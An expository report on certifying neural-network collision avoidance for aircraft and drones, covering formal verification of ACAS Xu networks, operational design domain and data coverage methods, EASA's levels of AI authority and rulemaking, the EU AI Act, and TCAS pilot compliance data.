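They also made the task as easy as possible for the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Even so, the program usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the networks commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the intruder was catching up from behind, and the aircraft was already moving clear of its path. The networks turned the aircraft back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

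When the intruder could fly at any speed in the permitted range, Bak and Tran proved safety only for very fast aircraft, flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots). The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another collision. They also proved safety for a slow aircraft, but only with its speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. Both proofs apply only to the version with rounded inputs, so they would cover a real aircraft only if its installed software included the rounding.

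In one failure, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder crossed the line directly behind the aircraft. At that crossing, the number for the intruder's direction jumped from −π to π. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input scale, which suggests that the jump caused the failure. An engineer might fix this by representing the direction without a jump.

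Random simulation would have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, with the same favourable assumptions. When the aircraft started at the same altitude and stayed there, each batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none.

These results concern an early prototype and provide little evidence of how often it would fail in real traffic. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so it is unclear which failures came from the compression and which were already in the table. The networks failed under ideal conditions, so noisy sensors and slow pilots cannot fully explain the failures.

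Rounding could also be part of a solution. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a large table, because it can receive only a finite number of inputs and engineers can run it on each one. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and elsewhere have proposed a related design called a Safety Net, which combines a network with a small table of corrections for situations where the network's output differs from the original table's. The single network that Julian and colleagues trained chose a different advisory from the table in about 2% of 120 million situations, so it would need about 2.4 million corrections. With the corrections in place, engineers could again use evidence about the original table. The design would not help with a network trained by reinforcement learning, which has no table to compare against.

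### Declaring where the network is meant to work

Every proof described so far starts with a range of inputs. Choosing that range, and deciding whether the training and test data represent it properly, is a large part of learning assurance. DLR has been working through these decisions for pyCASX, an open-source collision avoidance system with two neural-network components. HCAS gives turn advisories, and VCAS gives climb and descent advisories. They are simplified relatives of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa.

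EASA requires developers to declare an operational design domain for each learned component, but does not prescribe how. A master's thesis by Werner (2025), *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, set out a first method. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, developed it further. For pyCASX, the steps were:

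1. **Describe the operation.** pyCASX advises pilots of aeroplanes in one class of European airspace. Both aircraft must broadcast their position by radio, and the two do not coordinate their manoeuvres.
2. **List the conditions for the whole system.** These include altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 ft, airspeeds up to 600 knots, and climbs or descents of up to 5,000 ft per minute.
3. **Find the learned parts.** Only the components that calculate the advisories use neural networks. The position sensors, display and loudspeaker go through the normal approval process.
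4. **Translate the conditions into what each network receives.** VCAS uses the difference in altitude between the aircraft, not the altitude itself. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends at 5,000 ft per minute for 60 seconds, the difference changes by 10,000 ft, so the range is −10,000 to 10,000 ft.
5. **Look for anything missing.** Werner and colleagues drew a diagram of everything that affects an encounter and found that they had left out the pilot's reaction time.
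6. **Have experts check the result.** They compare it with the relevant standards and with other data.

The result for HCAS has 16 attributes. An earlier version for the same task, from a research consortium working for EASA, has six, all numerical ranges such as distance and speed. Werner and colleagues argue that the shorter version leaves out conditions that affect which advisory is best. For example, it does not limit the intruder to aeroplanes, so the data could include helicopters. It also sets no minimum turn rate for the aircraft. If an aircraft turned too slowly, a monitor using the shorter version would not detect that the network was outside its intended conditions.

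Some of the values in the new version were assumed for convenience. Werner and colleagues assumed that GPS positions had no error and, as earlier research had done, set the pilot's reaction time to zero, whereas TCAS allows five seconds. A developer who wanted to use pyCASX in a real cockpit would have to change these values, collect new data and repeat the proofs. Reviewers can at least challenge the assumptions because they are listed.

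### Checking the data against the domain

EASA asks for data that are representative, meaning that they follow the expected distribution, and complete, meaning that they include the relevant combinations of conditions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured representativeness in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, using 1.97 million rows of data for each pyCASX component, taken from earlier simulations.

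They divided the range of each input into bins, usually 100, and checked how many contained any data. They then compared the share of data in each bin with a target share. One of their measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

where P(x) is the target share for bin x and Q(x) is the actual share. D is zero when the two match, and it grows quickly when bins that should contain a lot of data have very little.

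The ForMuLA project had used the chi-squared test, a standard pass-or-fail test, but it did not work with so much data. Suppose two bins should each contain half the data, and the actual split is 50.2% to 49.8%. With 1.97 million rows, the chi-squared value is about 32, far above the usual limit of 3.84, so the data fail over a trivial difference. Stefani and colleagues therefore used Cramér's V, which removes the effect of sample size. In this example it is 0.004, which indicates an excellent match.

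EASA sets no limits for either measure, so the researchers proposed their own. A divergence below 0.15 or a V below 0.2 counts as good or better, while a divergence of 0.5 or a V of 0.4 counts as a failure.

| Component and input | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: difference in altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| VCAS: own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
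| VCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| HCAS: distance | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| HCAS: direction of intruder | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| HCAS: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.56 |
| HCAS: intruder speed | 100% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Stefani and colleagues require data in every bin and a good score on both measures. Four of the eight inputs meet these requirements. Filling most of the bins is not enough. For example, the data for the difference in altitude covered nearly the whole range of 2,800 ft above and below the aircraft, but most of them lay within 500 ft.

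The passes and failures both depend on the target distributions the researchers chose. They based these on expert judgement, and they acknowledge that real encounters also tend to involve small differences in altitude, so that failure may be partly due to the target. The good result for intruder speed is less impressive because this study declared a range of only 845 to 868 feet per second, a span of about 14 knots, whereas Werner and colleagues had declared 0 to 600 knots for the same component. Stefani and colleagues used the simulations to demonstrate the method and did not design them to cover the whole domain.

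Completeness is a bigger problem because the number of combinations grows quickly. With the bins used for HCAS, the five inputs in the table can combine in 2 billion ways, and 1.97 million rows can cover at most 0.1% of them. In its guidance, EASA expects developers to cover pairs of conditions, which is much more manageable because there are only about 68,000 pairs of bins. But a failure may occur only when three or more conditions are present at once, and the collisions Bak and Tran found depended on particular combinations of both speeds, the headings and the positions.

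Other researchers have tried to cover more of the combinations by grouping similar scenarios or by splitting the domain into smaller parts. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), a companion paper from DLR, finds that grouping does not account for complex interactions between conditions. It also finds that splitting does not specify how small the parts should be and, because it relies on sampling, covers the domain only on average. The paper concludes that developers still lack a systematic process for showing the completeness that EASA asks for.

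### When another network supplies the inputs

pyCASX receives positions that other aircraft broadcast. A drone with cameras has to find the intruder first, often using another neural network. A proof about the decision network then covers only the positions it is given. If the detector misses the intruder, the proof is still correct but does nothing to prevent a collision.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Let m be the probability that the detector misses the intruder for the whole encounter, and r the risk ratio when it does not. If misses are equally likely in safe and dangerous encounters, the overall risk ratio is:

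risk ratio = m + (1 − m) × r

If the detector misses 5% of intruders and r is 0.1, the overall ratio is 0.145. Even a perfect decision network could not reduce it below 0.05. The ratio could be higher in practice, because an aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the camera's view and may be harder to spot.

Detection is also harder to verify, because engineers can define "500 ft away" exactly but can't define what every aircraft looks like in all lighting. Durand and colleagues therefore treated their own vision network, which finds runways for automatic landing, as a black box and estimated its failure rate against a target of one failure per 10,000 approaches. They had 3,488 real test images from nine flights. Even if each image counted as a separate approach and the network made no mistakes, this would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 in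 1,160.

Durand and colleagues used an algorithm that chooses simulated approaches likely to reveal where the network starts to fail. After 33 rounds, it estimated 58 failures per 10,000 approaches. They had deliberately stopped it early to show what a developer could do after missing the target. One option was to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it worked well enough. Restricting a collision avoidance detector to short distances would help less, because the aircraft would have less time to manoeuvre.

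### The standard for learned components

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Cofer's outline of a 2023 draft starts with the operational design domain and the data. The developer then verifies the trained model, including how it responds to new inputs, small disturbances and conditions near the edge of the domain. In the last two stages, the developer puts the model into aircraft software and checks that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's hardware.

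In February 2026, Werner and colleagues expected the standard to be first published that year. It will not be binding until an authority such as EASA or the FAA accepts it, as with the ACAS X standard.

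## How do aviation requirements change with the machine's authority?

The same neural network can advise a pilot or steer the aircraft directly. When it steers, the safety argument has to rely more on tests and proofs of the network, because a pilot may be unable to correct a bad turn in time. EASA therefore sorts AI applications by how much authority they have and adjusts its requirements accordingly. For now, most of those requirements are guidance or proposals.

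### Who decides, who acts and who can override

EASA (2026) outlined four broad levels of AI, numbered 0 to 3, to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The main guidance document, EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (usually called Issue 2), came out in March 2024 and splits each of Levels 1 to 3 in two. The table applies the levels to a small survey drone that carries an avoidance network.

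| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | On the drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person, with no input from the system | A person | Not relevant | Software tags recorded video, and no decision depends on it |
| 1A | The pilot | The pilot | The pilot | The screen marks an approaching aircraft |
| 1B | The pilot, with advice | The pilot | The pilot | The screen recommends "turn left" and the pilot steers |
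| 2A and 2B | The pilot or the system | The system | The pilot, at any time | The drone turns while the pilot watches |
| 3A | The system | The system | A person monitoring remotely | The drone turns, and an operator in a control centre can step in |
| 3B | The system | The system | Nobody | The drone turns with no person involved |

The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 depends on who carries out the action. If the pilot must approve each turn but the autopilot flies it, the application is at Level 2, even though the pilot still makes every decision. A developer who adds a "confirm" button to an advisory screen and connects it to the autopilot must therefore meet extra objectives.

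EASA divides Level 2 into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the system helps the user reach the user's own goal under a fixed division of tasks. In collaboration, the person and the system share a goal and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they go. An avoidance turn that lasts a few seconds leaves little time to discuss such changes.

The line between Levels 2 and 3 is harder to draw for drones, because EASA describes 3A as operation under remote monitoring and a drone's pilot is always remote. Authority is a more useful way to tell them apart. At Level 2, the pilot keeps full oversight and remains accountable for the flight. At Level 3, the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions. A pilot who follows one drone throughout its flight would fit Level 2, while an operator who monitors a dozen and steps in only when something goes wrong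 would fit 3A.

EASA's Level 1 corresponds to a human deciding, Levels 2 and 3A to a human supervising, and Level 3B to no human being able to intervene in time. But these levels describe how designers intend the system to work. If an intruder appears two seconds before a collision, no human can intervene in time on a Level 2 drone either, yet it is still classified as Level 2.

### A separate scale for the consequences of failure

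The level of authority does not indicate how much harm a failure could do. A 3B drone surveying an empty quarry might at worst hit another small drone, whereas a 1B adviser on an airliner could contribute to hundreds of deaths. Aviation has long used a second scale, the assurance level, to account for potential harm.

Development assurance levels for aircraft run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Levels B, C and D cover failures that would be hazardous, major and minor, respectively. Developers use a safety assessment to determine the effects of each failure, then assign a level to every item of software and hardware. Higher levels require more evidence.

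In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA explains that it classifies AI systems by their authority and also adjusts their assurance requirements according to safety impact, as it does for conventional systems.

The two scales are separate, but a change in authority can change the assurance level. Suppose a wrong turn by the survey drone counts as a major failure while a pilot is watching, because the pilot can usually correct it. If the operator removes the pilot, the same wrong turn is more likely to end in a collision, and the safety assessment may classify it as hazardous. The network would then move from level C to level B, even though its software has not changed.

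Under Issue 2, that move would put the drone beyond what EASA would accept. EASA wrote that it would initially accept only applications with no learned items at levels A or B. It had limited experience with its own guidance, and it did not yet have a way for developers to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at those levels. For unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, it would accept only level D.

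A designer can sometimes develop an item less rigorously because an independent item protects against the same failure. In Issue 2, EASA does not allow this for items inside the part of the system that contains the learned model. A drone maker could still add a conventional backup, but could not use it to justify developing the network to a lower level of rigor.

### Level 1B: the network recommends a turn

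EASA arranges its requirements in four blocks. Every developer must complete the trustworthiness analysis, which describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. The depth of the other three (AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation) can vary with the AI level and the assurance level.

**Assurance.** Conventional development follows a V shape, with each design step matched by a later test. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that EASA extends this to a W by adding steps for training the model and verifying what it has learned. The developer of the drone's network would have to test it against a formal specification and show that it is stable and robust across its whole operational design domain, including rare combinations of conditions.

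According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, EASA wants evidence that no safety gaps remain inside the operational design domain, so evidence about averages is not enough. One approach EASA suggests is to divide the range of inputs into small boxes, then check how much data each box contains and whether the model behaves stably there.

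EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than it did in testing. One standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, works as follows. If the network makes errors in a share e of n independent test situations, then with probability of at least 1 − δ its true error rate E satisfies:

E ≤ e + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Suppose the network chooses the wrong turn in 2% of 10,000 test situations. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is about 0.012, so the true error rate is at most about 3.2%. Reducing the margin from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million test situations.

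The bound applies to collision avoidance only if the situations the drone meets in service follow the same distribution as the test data, which the bound cannot establish. The test situations must also be independent, so a developer cannot count 60 successive seconds of one encounter as 60 tests.

AI assurance also covers data recording. The drone has to store enough information for the operator to monitor its safety in service and for investigators to reconstruct an accident. EASA's September paper says that an AI tool used during development, for example to label training images, may not need its own approval as long as someone fully and independently verifies its output.

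**Human factors.** The pilot needs operational explainability, so the recommendation has to be clear and arrive in time to be useful. Issue 2 also has guidance on designing the interface and handling user errors and system failures. On the drone, for example, the developer would have to consider what the pilot sees when the camera fails, because the pilot could take an empty screen to mean that no aircraft are nearby.

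EASA accepts that developers may not be able to fully open the "AI black box" and meet every assurance and human-factors objective. Safety risk mitigation addresses the remaining risk. For instance, the drone's software could withdraw the recommendation whenever the encounter falls outside the conditions covered by the training data.

**Accountability.** The pilot chooses the manoeuvre and flies it. EASA considers that Level 1 leaves accountability as it is under current practice.

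### Level 2: the drone turns while the pilot watches

The learning assurance objectives still apply when the drone turns by itself, but the developer may need a different network to meet them. A network that copies a table computed for human response times may not suit an autopilot, which can begin a turn almost immediately.

The developer would therefore have to replace the pilot's reaction time in the operational design domain with the autopilot's delay. If the network were retrained, it would need new evidence. Even if the original network proved suitable, tests of the complete system would have to include the turn that the autopilot actually flies.

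Most of the additional objectives concern human factors. Issue 2 introduces guidance on human-AI teaming at this level because the person and the system now share control. For the survey drone, the pilot would need to see the planned turn, be able to cancel it, and know who is flying after cancelling it. The ethics assessment also covers loss of skills, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "risk of de-skilling" among the assessment's objectives. A pilot who has watched the drone avoid traffic for a year may be out of practice when the system fails.

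A pilot override can count as risk mitigation only if the pilot can actually use it. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. In a five-second encounter, the pilot would have to notice the intruder, judge that the drone's turn was wrong and send a correction, all over a radio link. A developer who wants to count the override as mitigation would need to show that pilots can do this.

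The pilot is still accountable at Level 2. EASA states that the end user "consistently remains accountable for the operations", as under current practice.

Pilots' organisations object to the transfer of authority itself. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that might grant AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. Its 2025 paper with the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation*, calls for humans to keep full control and accountability in all operations.

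Control and accountability belong together, because it would be unfair to hold a pilot accountable for a turn that nobody could have stopped. But leaving every decision to the pilot would not solve this problem in the fastest encounters, because the pilot would also have too little time to decide.

### Level 3A: the drone turns under remote safeguarding

Issue 2 sets no objectives for Level 3. EASA released the first draft that covers it, Proposed Issue 3, in June 2026. The draft addresses "advanced automation", where the end user may be remote or absent. Its objectives could still change, but some of the differences for the drone follow from how it is controlled.

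Assurance requires that the network work without someone checking each turn. The safety assessment also has to cover everything that connects the operator to the drone. If the radio link fails, the drone is in effect at 3B until the link returns. A developer would need to show either that such gaps are rare and short enough, or that the drone is safe without the operator.

The main human-factors problem is getting the operator's attention. A pilot following one drone may notice an odd turn, but an operator with a dozen drones depends on an alert. An operator who was looking at something else must be able to tell from the alert which drone is involved and what is happening. For avoidance turns, the operator may be more useful before the encounter, for example by recalling a drone whose detector has started to perform badly.

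Risk mitigation can rely less on the operator for the same reason. If the operator cannot intervene during the turn, another safeguard has to limit the effects of a wrong turn.

EASA has not settled who would be accountable. In Issue 2, it said that Level 3 guidance would need to consider how the transfer of authority affects accountability. In September 2026, it was still listing, among its questions for authorities, who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation. For the drone, the candidates are the operator in the control centre, the company that runs the service and the manufacturer. Holding the operator accountable is the hardest to justify if one person has too many drones to follow.

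### Level 3B: the drone turns with no person involved

At 3B, no user is available to receive an explanation or override the drone. Operational explainability therefore matters less during the encounter, while development explainability and data recording matter more, because engineers and investigators will have to reconstruct events without a pilot's account.

Human factors still matter. Someone still has to decide whether the drone may take off, which means knowing its limits and checking the weather and traffic against them. Maintenance staff need to recognise when a detector is getting worse. The pilots of other aircraft matter too, although they may not know that the drone is there.

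The largest change is in assurance and risk mitigation. Any safety argument that relied on a person to catch mistakes must now rely on the network or another technical safeguard. The assurance level is also most likely to rise at this point, so the developer may face stricter requirements on both scales at once. Only people and organisations outside the encounter can be held accountable, and EASA has yet to say how accountability should be divided among them.

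Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and expects 3B approvals in 2050. These dates are second-hand, and EASA's September paper gives none. They may also be a poor guide to small drones, which can use technology that would not be accepted on an airliner for many years.

### From guidance to rules

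EASA is turning its guidance into rules through a project called RMT.0742. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the project on Issue 2 and divide it into four tasks:

- propose a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation
- write general guidance and acceptable ways to comply with it
- adapt the rules for the areas of aviation named in the EU AI Act
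- adapt the rules for other areas, such as aerodromes.

EASA published its first Notice of Proposed Amendment on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with detailed specifications for the general framework. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, but leaves reinforcement learning for later.

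The first proposal would not by itself change the rules for a particular aircraft or drone. EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to connect the general framework to existing regulations. The regulations to be amended include those for aircraft certification, air operations, pilot licences, and the design and operation of drones.

Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the second proposal had not appeared by 10 September 2026. He adds that comments on the first closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them.

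Proposed Issue 3 belongs to a separate series of guidance papers. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. EASA describes it as the last paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA still called the paper a "proposed issue" in September.

### Does the limit on critical systems still stand?

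EASA told Halldale that its newer proposal, NPA 2025-07, still restricts the criticality of AI systems initially and prevents safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. A developer can improve the drone's network with new data, but has to train it offline and introduce the update through a controlled, documented process.

The draft industry standard for learned components, ARP6983/ED-324, has a similar limit. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that developers cannot use it for an item above level C. For aircraft, this matches EASA's Issue 2. For air traffic management, which has its own assurance scales, the draft standard would be slightly more permissive, allowing software levels SWAL 2 and AL 3, which Issue 2 excludes.

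The requirements also depend on how the network learned. The draft standard covers only offline supervised learning. The ACAS Xu networks count as supervised learning because they learned to reproduce scores from an existing table. A policy learned by trial and error, such as the one for the Crazyflie drone, falls outside the draft standard, the first NPA and the main scope of Issue 2, even if it only advises a pilot. So far, only Proposed Issue 3 addresses such policies.

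The limit spares EASA from having to judge the most dangerous applications one by one, with little experience and no agreed way to meet the hardest objectives. But it can also exclude a system that would reduce the overall risk. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. A drone too small to carry radar, for example, may have no good alternative to a learned detector.

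Developers may be able to work within the limit by restricting the operation. If the survey drone flies only in closed airspace over unpopulated land, a wrong turn could destroy the drone but would be unlikely to hurt anyone. The safety assessment might then support level C or D, even with nobody watching. That assessment would not justify using the same network at a busy airport.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

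The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems across the economy. Two are especially relevant to collision avoidance systems.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities, limits and known risks. For the drone, these might include the maximum intruder speed the system can handle and the distance at which its detector becomes unreliable.

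Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Depending on the circumstances, they must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, ignore or override its output, and stop it safely. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

Because aviation already has its own safety law, these articles apply to the drone maker only indirectly, through that law. Article 108 of the AI Act amends Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic regulation for European aviation safety. The European Commission must now take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2) into account when it adopts certain aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements.

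Slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, link the ethics objectives in EASA's existing guidance to the Act's Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data, and Articles 13 and 14. Some of these links are straightforward because EASA already asks for explanations that suit the user, and a person can override the system at Levels 1 and 2.

Level 3B is more difficult because nobody oversees the drone during the encounter. An operator could supervise the service as a whole, checking its records and grounding the drones if their performance declines, but could not stop an individual turn. Article 108 requires lawmakers to take human oversight into account but does not require them to copy Article 14 word for word, so they have some room to decide whether this kind of supervision is enough. EASA's final rules will have to make that choice clear.

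EU lawmakers have since amended the Act. The UK Government's *EM on proposal to amend EU regulations on AI rules (COM(2025)836)* describes the proposal, which would simplify the AI rules and change both the AI Act and the aviation regulation. The National Law Review reported that the resulting law entered into force in July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A drone maker cannot work out from those dates when aviation requirements will apply, because the aviation rules still have to be written.

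### What binds a developer today

Existing aviation safety rules apply to a drone or aircraft whether or not it contains a neural network. The documents written specifically for AI have a weaker status.

| Document | Status | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | Law | Indirect: it binds the people who write aviation rules |
| Issue 2 | Published guidance | Not binding by itself, but EASA can apply it to a project |
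| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, comments closed | None yet |
| Second NPA | Not published as of 10 September 2026 | None yet |
| Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance, comments closed | None yet |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft standard | None until an authority accepts it |

Parts of EASA's AI guidance can become binding on one applicant while remaining advice for others. When an aircraft has a new feature that the existing rules do not cover, EASA can set special conditions for its certification. EASA said in its 2023 roadmap that it was already using special conditions to apply its first two AI papers to certification projects.

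EASA states in Issue 2 that following the guidance does not guarantee a product's approval. A system that detects traffic with a camera, which Waller lists among the concrete uses of AI in aviation, would be an important test for collision avoidance. If it only points out traffic to a pilot, it would be at the lowest level of authority that involves a user.

### The American and British approaches

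The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for developing methods and creates no requirements for manufacturers. The FAA organises it around guiding principles instead of levels of machine authority. The principles include introducing AI step by step and working within the existing aviation safety system. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.

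Another of its principles is to avoid treating AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility remains with the people who design and use it. EASA's levels describe a system as having "authority", which could blur that responsibility if readers took the word literally. But the levels make it clearer to a developer what changes when the drone goes from advising to turning by itself.

EASA also requires an ethics assessment for every application, while the FAA leaves the ethical use of AI outside its roadmap. The difference may be small for an avoidance network, because the main concern is safety, which both regulators cover in the safety assessment.

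American and European requirements may move closer through the joint standard, which engineers from both sides are writing as a single text. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives December 2026 as the standard's target publication date. If both authorities accept it, a manufacturer could give them much of the same evidence about its network, although each authority would still decide separately whether to certify.

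The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) has published recommendations for machine learning in military aircraft. For early applications, it recommends suitable training methods, such as supervised learning with large, high-quality datasets, and models that remain fixed once installed in an aircraft. It also recommends that operators use these models only within a defined operational design domain. The recommendations do not apply to a civil survey drone, which comes under the UK CAA.

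## What does a person who makes the decision need?

At EASA's Level 1, the system recommends a manoeuvre and a person decides whether to carry it out. What that person needs depends mainly on how much time they have. A pilot who receives a resolution advisory has seconds, and needs a simple instruction from a system they already trust. An air traffic controller often has minutes to consider a suggested solution, so the reasons for it can be useful.

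### Why a pilot cannot weigh reasons

When TCAS issues an advisory such as "climb, climb", the cockpit display marks the vertical speeds to fly in green and those to avoid in red. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains that the designers expected the pilot, after a five-second delay, to accelerate at 0.25 g until the aircraft reached a vertical speed of 1,500 ft per minute.

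Five more seconds of delay can more than halve the height an aircraft gains after an advisory. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one pilot receives a "climb" advisory 15 seconds before they meet, the shortest warning TCAS gives. The aircraft needs about three seconds to reach a climb rate of 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft per second. If the pilot responds after five seconds, the aircraft gains about 210 ft before they meet. If the pilot responds after ten, it gains only about 85 ft, which is within the 100 ft vertical limit for a near mid-air collision.

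The earlier traffic alert makes the crew more likely to see the other aircraft. Kuchar and Drumm model the chance of spotting it in each short time step as:

λ = βA / r²

Here A is the visible area of the other aircraft and r is its distance, so halving the distance quadruples the chance. The factor β depends on visibility, how many pilots are looking and whether an alert has prompted them to look.

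The traffic display shows where the other aircraft is, but pilots may not manoeuvre based on the display alone, because TCAS measures direction too imprecisely. A designer who adds information to a cockpit display therefore has to consider whether it is accurate enough for the decisions it might encourage.

Pilots are unlikely to learn to trust advisories from experience, because most advisories turn out to be unnecessary. A monitoring programme around Boston recorded 1,725 advisories in about 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. At the time, jet airliners had about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours worldwide. Even if collisions would have been 60 times as frequent without TCAS, only about one advisory in 14,000 would have prevented a collision. Some of the Boston advisories occurred during approaches to parallel runways, where the pilots could already see each other's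 aircraft.

Advisories are much rarer in Europe. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, found 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every ten years, so pilots have to practise their response in training. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, recommends recurrent training for both groups.

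### How often pilots comply

Pilots often do not respond as the designers assumed. In the Boston data, only 13% of responses to "climb" advisories were both prompt and strong enough. In 63%, the pilot manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24%, the pilot went the wrong way. Kuchar and Drumm believe some of these pilots had seen the other aircraft and decided they did not need to follow the advisory.

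Michalski and Drozdowski, who work for EUROCONTROL, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not assess 144 of these, because the data did not show which vertical speeds the pilot had to avoid. The table gives the results eight seconds after the advisory, for the main types of advisory.

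| Advisory | Number | Followed | Right direction, too weak | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 58% | 18% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 65% | 6% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 11% | 42% |
| All assessed | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% |

The remaining responses were stronger than necessary.

These figures depend partly on how the researchers defined compliance. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 ft per minute when the pilot receives a "climb" advisory. If the pilot responds exactly as the designers assumed, the aircraft will be climbing at about 450 ft per minute after eight seconds. The table's method requires at least 1,200 ft per minute, so it counts this response as too weak.

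Michalski and Drozdowski therefore tried a second method, which allows for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's starting speed. With this method, 55% of pilots had followed the advisory after eight seconds, and another 31% had followed it weakly. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, puts responses in the wrong direction at 1% with this method. The first method gave 34%, and the difference matters because these are the most dangerous responses. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the first method counts too many, but say that only data recorded on the aircraft could settle the question. The radar system updated every four seconds, so they could not tell exactly when an advisory began.

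Under both methods, compliance with "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 33%, even when the researchers allowed pilots 12 or 16 seconds.

Pilots also responded poorly when TCAS strengthened or reversed its advice, which it does when the first manoeuvre is not working. Under the first method, 18 of 29 responses to such advisories were too weak or in the wrong direction. The sample is small, but pilots have the least time left in these encounters.

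Pilots often failed to comply with advisories at high altitude as well as at low altitude. The common explanation, that pilots ignore low-altitude advisories because they can see the other aircraft, therefore covers only some of the cases. The study did not investigate pilots' reasons, so it cannot show how much of the problem comes from distrust, surprise, poor training or a reasonable decision based on what the pilot could see.

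### What non-compliance does to the risk

A risk ratio calculated for obedient pilots overstates the protection that a system gives in service. An advisory that the pilot ignores has the same effect as an intruder that a detector misses, so if a share q of pilots ignore the advisory, the average risk ratio is again:

R = q + (1 − q) × r

Here r is the risk ratio when the pilot complies. With r = 0.125 and 20% of pilots ignoring the advisory, the average risk ratio is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the system cuts the risk to 30% of what it would be without the system, instead of 12.5%.

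The same formula can help a developer decide what to improve. Better software that halves r would reduce the average from 0.3 to 0.25, while training that halves the share of pilots who ignore advisories would reduce it to about 0.21. *Assessment of Pilot Responses to RA*, which describes guidance from EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, calls the pilot's response the most important single factor in TCAS performance.

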